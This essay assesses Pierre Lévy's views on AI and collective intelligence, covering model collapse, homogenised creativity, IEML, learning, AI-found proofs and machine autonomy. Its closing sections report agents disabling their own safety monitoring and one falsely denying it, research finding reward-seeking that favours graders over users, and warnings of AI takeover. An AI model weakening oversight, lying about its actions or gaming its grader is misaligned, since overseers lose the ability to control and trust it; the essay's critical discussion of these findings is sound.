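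His charge against Wikipedia is more serious and less well supported. In June 2025, Lévy had presented the encyclopedia as a triumph of collective intelligence, while warning that some articles on current events were biased. By November he was making the contested claim that Islamists and Hamas supporters had used Wikipedia's own rules to take over "a large number" of articles ("several" in English). The sources he lists include opinion pieces, a report by the Anti-Defamation League (an American advocacy group), and news of a dispute over the article on genocide in Gaza. They document a bitter fight between editors but don't establish that one side took over the articles. He also says that the Islamist point of view is now engraved in language models, and lists an opinion article in *The Jewish Chronicle* as his source. Testing this would require comparing models trained with and without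 the disputed articles, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

### Models that learn from models

The circuit could also go wrong without propagandists. In July 2023 Lévy warned of a "dangerous vicious circle" in which models learn from a web increasingly written by other models. He added that the low-paid workers who correct models' errors were using generative AI to do it.

A year later, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, published in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace the whole dataset, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

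When each model is trained on texts written by the previous one, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain village, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, the next model cannot learn from them that the village exists. Common subjects almost never vanish this way, so the texts become a little more ordinary with each generation.

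The collapse depends on throwing the human texts away. When Shumailov's team kept 10 per cent of the original data at each step, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the earlier data and added the new output to it. In linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first model if the datasets accumulate. Experiments with language and image models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

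Lévy's circuit is closer to the second case, because new writing joins the digital memory without erasing the old, but that does not make it safe. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can cap what a model gains from a larger dataset. Developers also need continued access to human text, and Li and colleagues found that independent publishers were leaving the newest collections. These results support Lévy's 2023 proposal to put more effort into Wikipedia, Wikidata and other verified sources.

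### Better work, more alike

Lévy hopes that people and models will amplify each other. Experiments give some support for this for individuals. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Science Advances*, asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by writers who had access to five AI ideas about 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful (roughly, publishable) than stories written without help. The less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than those written without them.

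The same thing happens in brainstorming. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) analysed experiments in which people invented things with and without ChatGPT. In one task, people had to design a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of those who had used ChatGPT independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a cultural version of the effect among 118 Indian and American participants. AI suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards American styles.

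This should trouble Lévy more than it seems to. A thousand people who start from the same model's suggestions lose the independence that the people guessing the weight of Galton's ox needed, even if each person's work has improved.

These experiments mostly cover one turn of the circuit. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the whole circuit, with more than 800 participants from over 40 countries. Each person saw ideas from earlier participants, mixed in some groups with ideas from ChatGPT, and then added one that later participants might see. Where people saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more diverse over time, but individual ideas became no more creative. Perhaps the AI ideas stopped people from copying one another, whereas in the story experiment the AI was the only common influence. So the circuit does not have to make everyone think alike, but private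 use of the same few chatbots looks much more like the conditions in which it does.

### Deliberation and IEML

Lévy finds that the circuit lacks open deliberation about how to organise the shared memory. Somebody has to decide, for instance, which concepts a database uses and which categories contain which others. He points out that the large web companies keep their maps of concepts secret. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, publishes its own, but most people find it hard to use, and it offers only one scheme although different communities need many. Specialists have built hundreds of other schemes by hand, at great expense, but most are incompatible with each other.

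He designed IEML as a common language for such schemes. Its six basic elements are emptiness, virtual, actual, sign, being and thing, and users combine them by fixed rules. On his French blog, Lévy gives a small example by pairing the last three. Each pair describes something that starts as one element and becomes another:

| Starts as | Becomes sign | Becomes being | Becomes thing |
|---|---|---|---|
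| **Sign** | thought | language | memory |
| **Being** | society | affect | world |
| **Thing** | truth | life | space |

In IEML, memory is a sign becoming a thing, as when someone carves a name in stone, and truth is a state of things becoming a statement. A program can work out from the concepts' positions alone that memory and truth are opposites in this sense, and that memory has the same starting point as thought and language. A language model would have to infer such relations from the way people use the words. In IEML they follow from how the expressions are built, which is what Lévy means by computable semantics. The calculation is exact, but it depends on his philosophical choices. Someone else might say that memory turns experience into signs and put it in a different cell.

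In October 2023, on INTLEKT's blog, Lévy proposed combining IEML with neural models. One model would translate ordinary language into IEML and back, so that few people would need to learn it. Another would sort a community's data under the concepts its members had agreed on, or generate new data from them. Each community could keep its own network of concepts and still compare it with others'.

Lévy called an earlier version of this plan a "concrete utopia" whose immediate purpose was to make people think. His 2023 posts describe no community that organises its memory this way and no test in which IEML improves a neural model, and all six works listed at the end of the October post are his own. Hybrid systems have worked elsewhere. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, paired a language model with a program that makes strict deductions, and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry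 problems. But mathematicians already agree on the definitions used in geometry. The editors of Wikipedia's articles on Gaza still cannot agree on which events to call genocide, although they share a database, written rules and public discussion pages, an arrangement about as close to Lévy's open deliberation as anything online. They could use IEML to state their disagreement precisely, but they would still have to decide whose view should prevail.

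### Learning and writing

Lévy's advice to learners does not depend on IEML. He tells them to keep memorising, to practise abstraction and synthesis, to question a chatbot at length instead of accepting its first answer, and to place facts in their different contexts. In the classroom, Lévy would let AI take part in debates and arrange students' contributions into a document that the group then criticises and improves. He would also include AI in assessment.

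A large experiment supports his insistence on personal effort. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. Lévy's advice leaves out the design of the tool, which mattered as much as the students' attitude.

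Lévy is strictest about writing. In Intlekt's *Humanism and artificial intelligence*, the Porto Alegre talk, he says AI may prepare files, organise notes or edit a text, but should never replace writing except for administrative tasks. He says that to stop writing in the first person "is to stop thinking".

The French philosopher Anne Alombert shares the fear but describes the danger differently. She follows Bernard Stiegler, who argued that people lose a skill when they hand it over to a machine, as craftsmen did in the factories. In *De la bêtise artificielle* (2025), she applies this to expression. People form their thoughts by writing them down, so a machine that writes for them may weaken their ability to think, while filling the web with standardised text. A 2026 collection listed by EUR ArTeC, a French graduate research school, includes her chapter on AI as an "(anti)intellectual"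 technology. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) takes a similar line. It describes language models as an industrial system for producing text and focuses on what this automation does to people, leaving aside whether machines think.

Lévy treats writing for oneself as a discipline that each person can choose. Alombert's comparison with factories suggests that many people will lose that choice because of employers and deadlines. Lévy concedes more to her than he may intend when he makes an exception for administrative tasks, since forms, reports and emails are most of what many people write.

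## What models can do, and whether they act on their own

Lévy's advice to keep writing assumes that a chatbot can help people think but cannot think for them. His view of what models can and cannot do has shifted since 2023. In October of that year, Lévy (2023), in *Artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence*, wrote that models were not reliable knowledge bases and could not justify their results. Lévy (2025), in *Symbolism, Digital Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, added that they had no understanding of time, causality or space. Lévy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence and AI*, a text for secondary-school teachers in Quebec, warned that AI does not tell "the truth" but reproduces what it has learned. His main claims, in order of date, are these:

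| Date | What Lévy grants | What he denies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | endless new arrangements of symbols | any guarantee of truth |
| October 2023 | a synthesis of shared memory | reliable knowledge, justification of results, autonomy |
| January 2025 | synthesis on demand, on a scale no human brain could manage | consciousness, and any grasp of time, causality or space |
| June 2025 | a mentor and a first-resort encyclopedia | an eye for what is most original in a text |
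| 4 November 2025 | better answers on the classics than on current affairs; advice and coaching | being more than a tool |
| 14 November 2025 | relevant texts and engaging dialogue | consciousness, purpose, emotion |
| March 2026 | rephrasing, interim summaries, playing devil's advocate | telling "the truth" |
| May 2026 | command of grammar and dialogue, memory of the user | inner life and autonomy; he doubts that it has a will |

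Anyone can check the denials about truth, justification and space against what models do, but this check doesn't work for consciousness and will, because a program might perform perfectly without either.

### Errors

In March 2026 Lévy wrote that AIs "inevitably make mistakes" because they are probabilistic. They still made mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), for which Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, so each got about 11 to 22 wrong. When models had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. The exam covers mistakes of every kind, and 73 per cent of them came from visual perception, so it is only a rough guide to how often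 a chatbot gets a fact wrong. Even with 97 per cent accuracy, a model has only about a 74 per cent chance of answering ten such questions in a row correctly, if its errors are independent.

Lévy's warning about chatbot errors is better than his explanation of them, because probabilistic programs can be extremely reliable. The usual tests for large prime numbers rely on random choices, and each repetition cuts the chance of a wrong answer by at least three quarters, so fifty repetitions make an error practically impossible. Chatbots go wrong because nothing comparable checks most of what they write.

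Lévy overstates the reliability of tools such as Google's NotebookLM, which confine a model to documents its user supplies. In the March text he writes that students can use them to question a class's own collection without any risk of hallucinations, the false statements that models invent. But a model can still misread the documents it is given, and the European broadcasters' 2025 study found assistants attributing statements to the wrong source.

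His remark about space fits current models only partly, since they can prove new theorems in geometry but still have trouble reading a picture. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and described it as innovative because it drew on a distant field.

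### The Unique Games proof

The denial about justification has fared worst. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, the values might be 0, 1 and 2, counting round from 2 back to 0, and the rules might be that b is one more than a, c is one more than b, and c is one more than a. The first two rules make c two more than a, which breaks the third. It is possible to satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three.

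If a perfect solution exists, a computer can find it quickly. It picks a value for one variable, uses the rules to work out the others, and tries another value if it meets a contradiction. This method fails when even a few rules have to be broken, because one bad rule early in the chain makes the values after it wrong. Khot conjectured that it is then very hard even to tell nearly solvable puzzles from hopeless ones. More precisely, he conjectured that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is some number of possible values per variable for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some solution satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which no solution satisfies more than a share δ. If ε and δ are both 1 per cent, the task is to tell puzzles that are at least 99 per cent solvable from puzzles that are at most 1 per cent solvable. "NP-hard" means that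 a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

Suppose someone wants to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Khot and others had shown that, if the conjecture was true, guaranteeing even slightly more was NP-hard. The proof removed the "if" from this and many similar results.

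The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In this field, a construction is usually a method for turning any instance of one hard problem into an instance of another, and finding the right method often takes most of the effort.

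In October 2023 Lévy held that only symbolic AI could provide reliable, explicable knowledge. A model's proof that passes the proof checker Lean is a justification in the strictest sense, though it does not show how the model found the idea. Lean is itself a symbolic system, so Lévy was right that neural models would gain from a symbolic partner, although that partner was not his own language, IEML.

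### Does AI only express human intelligence?

In his essay of 14 November 2025 on INTLEKT's blog, Lévy dismissed as a fiction the idea of an autonomous AI that "surpasses" human intelligence, "when it in fact expresses and ...". People did pose the Unique Games Conjecture, spend 24 years working out its consequences, and write Lean, and a model would have had nothing to work on without them. But a human mathematician who proved the conjecture would have depended on the same inheritance, and Lévy himself holds that nobody is intelligent without one.

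If a completely new construction "expresses" human intelligence merely because its ingredients are human, then so does anything a model could produce, and we learn nothing about the machine from the phrase. Lévy may mean, more narrowly, that the answer was already scattered through the record, but Moshkovitz's judgement counts against that. Lévy's statement of March 2026 that AI reproduces what it has learned is also too weak to explain a proof that nobody had found.

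"Augments" is more accurate, at least for mathematics as a whole. Quanta Magazine reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on the unit distance result within weeks. The word is harder to apply to individuals. In August 2026, Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. One concerned what happens when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on it as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he described "a complicated mix of feelings", because that earlier work was among his proudest. He now knows more than he did, but the model solved the problem instead of helping him solve it.

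### What proof checkers and rewards add

In Lévy's account, models learn from what people have recorded. A proof checker adds verdicts on new proofs, which the record cannot contain. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some statement once in 10,000 attempts (the numbers here are invented). In 50,000 attempts it will produce about five correct proofs, with a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. That success rate is good enough if a checker can pick out the correct proofs, which would otherwise be lost among nearly 50,000 plausible failures.

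Developers can also feed the verdicts back into training. For example, if people usually try a popular method on some type of problem and occasionally a rare one, a model trained on their writings might use the popular method 90 per cent of the time and the rare one 10 per cent. If the popular method works once in ten tries and the rare one six times in ten, and developers retrain the model only on its successful attempts, it will use the rare method 40 per cent of the time after one round, 80 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. Real reinforcement learning is more complicated, but it also favours methods that succeed more often.

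A faithful compression of the record would have kept the ratio of 90 to 10, but training by reward reversed it, using evidence from the model's own trials. Lévy expects models to repeat common opinion, and this kind of training gives developers a way past that, though it is hard for outsiders to tell how much it contributed to the Unique Games proof. In June 2025 Lévy listed four things that shape a model's answers: the algorithms, the training data, corrections based on human feedback, and the user's instructions. He did not include programs that grade the model's work. He could easily add them, since people write the graders and choose the problems, but the model would then be a product of extensive practice as well as a compression of human memory.

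### The case against autonomy

Lévy makes his case most directly in the French version of his post of 30 November 2025. He argues that the expression "artificial intelligence" misleads because it implies that the machine is autonomous, and that conversation strengthens the error because a program that replies in sentences seems conscious. He also blames journalists who compete to write sensational articles, company heads who announce that artificial general intelligence is imminent, and AI researchers who alarm the public with apocalyptic predictions. Some of these researchers have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The shorter English version omits this passage.

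All this may explain why people would believe in autonomous machines even if there were none, but it cannot show that the belief is false. A researcher who predicts disaster after studying how models respond to training is not making the same mistake as a user who thinks a chatbot is fond of him.

In October 2023 Lévy wrote that a machine can look autonomous because it takes over functions of human bodies and minds and performs them outside us, but that this autonomy is "an optical illusion" with human society behind it. In January 2025 he compared the algorithm to a library, which does not remember anything itself.

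In the October post, Lévy says that an intelligent being must have "a certain autonomy": a self to maintain, goals of its own such as feeding or reproducing, and surroundings that get in its way. A language model has no such needs, so by this standard it is not autonomous, nor, strictly, intelligent. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense. They call a software agent autonomous if it can carry out a long task, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person approving every step. A program can easily meet this definition without meeting Lévy's. Lévy himself used the word in the engineers' sense in August 2026, when he listed "autonomous software agents" among the things that AI now offers everyone. He also predicted that robotic agents would share control of the "technocosm", his term for the world's connected machines and infrastructure.

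### The artificial person

Everyone who tried ChatGPT in 2022 used much the same program, but chatbots have since become personalised. In his May 2026 essay on INTLEKT's blog, Lévy gives several reasons for calling such a personalised model an "artificial person". He points out that the law already recognises persons without consciousness, such as companies. The program also takes part fully in dialogue, where it is "I" and "you" by turns, and Lévy cites the linguist Émile Benveniste, who held that all natural languages have the three grammatical persons. And because the program keeps a record of earlier conversations, users can go back over them and examine how their own thinking has developed. Lévy expects this to extend people's awareness of themselves, as writing and print did.

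Lévy thinks another reason is that people have always found meaning in relation to something larger than themselves, once God and later Reason or Humanity. The artificial person connects them to what he calls a "finite transcendence", made up of digital memory, the human population and the technocosm. All three are real and limited, but too large for any individual to grasp.

Lévy writes that the artificial person is "singular without being autonomous" and "a function without inner existence". Later in the essay, he asks whether it has an inner life, directs its thoughts at the world or has a will of its own, and answers "I doubt it very much". He then suspends judgement, borrowing the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term *epoché*, because nobody can verify by observation that a consciousness is present. These passages are hard to reconcile, since he cannot both leave the question open and state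 that there is no inner existence. They do mark a change from January 2025, when he flatly denied that computation could give rise to consciousness. He argued then that experience belongs to an animal organism and that meaning appears only to someone steeped in a culture.

Lévy's position changed less between November 2025 and May 2026 than it seems. In the 2025 talk on Intlekt's blog, he called AI "still only a tool" but, in the same sentence, also called it the new environment of thought. In May 2026 he gave the program a higher status, as a mediator, but explained its behaviour in almost the same way. He wrote that everything results from the interaction of a gigantic model, its "electronic harness" and the user's prompts. The harness is the surrounding equipment: web search, databases, further training, and connections to the user's files and tools.

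Lévy also expects these mediators to act for people, and imagines "software representatives in the cloud" negotiating introductions between their users. A representative can negotiate badly for its user whether or not it has an inner life.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Lévy accepts that AI is dangerous. In November 2025, on INTLEKT's blog, he worried that computing power was concentrated in two digital oligarchies, one American and one Chinese. In May 2026 he named crime, propaganda and surveillance by governments and companies as obvious threats. He thought three cultural dangers might be graver because they are harder to notice: endless repetition disguised by small variations, enslavement to fashion, and herd thinking. In all these cases, people use AI to harm others or let it make them lazy and dull. He doesn't discuss systems that do something nobody wanted.

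*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two incidents from that year in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Training by reward may be one source of such behaviour. In the earlier example, the rare method spread because it succeeded, and it would have spread in the same way if it had scored well by exploiting a flaw in the grading program. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a general tendency of this kind. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught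 each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it favoured. Later versions favoured the grader more. The situation was artificial and a released model would have had safety training, but the trend shows that more training by reward can make a model more inclined to please its grader.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, draws a much more alarming conclusion. He warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia (November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. Christiano's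 forecast is a personal judgement, and two incidents and an experiment on o3 fall far short of establishing it.

This reasoning does not depend on consciousness, however. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and an agent with access to real systems then carries that behaviour out. If monitoring gets in the way of a high score, training can favour behaviour that avoids the monitoring, whether or not the agent feels anything. Much simpler programs have done things their makers did not intend. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet far faster than he had planned. It slowed or disabled thousands of computers, though nobody supposed that it had a will. Lévy could keep all his doubts about machine consciousness and still have reason to take Christiano seriously.

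As of 1 December, Lévy had not responded to the autumn's incidents on his English blog, where his newest post was still the one from August. His texts do allow a reply, though the one given here is an inference. If everything results from model, harness and user together, then an agent that weakens its monitoring has not rebelled, because people gave it an instruction it could misread and access to the monitoring system. The sensible response would then be to correct both the instruction and the access, and to hold the people who arranged them responsible.

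This is sound practical advice, since an agent cannot switch off a system it cannot reach, but it is less convincing as an explanation. Højmark and colleagues compared versions of one model from a single training run and found that its inclinations changed during training, so at least part of the cause lay in the model. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the June 2025 interview, in which Lévy held users mainly responsible for what AI does. A user who gives a routine instruction is hardly the main culprit if the agent takes it as permission to weaken a safeguard. The three virtues he recommended to users in May 2026 (precise language, perseverance and critical thinking) also help little when an agent is working unobserved.

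Lévy once proposed a more ambitious remedy in *Towards Reasonable Agents* (November 2023). He wrote that AI had been let loose on the internet and that people now had to "tame and harness the monster". He wanted to make agents reasonable by teaching them IEML, so that they would understand sentences, have explicit models of their users' practical situations, and share concepts with one another. This might help an agent that misunderstands a routine instruction. But the researchers had told the later versions of o3 what their users or developers wanted, and those versions still tended to favour what the grader would reward.
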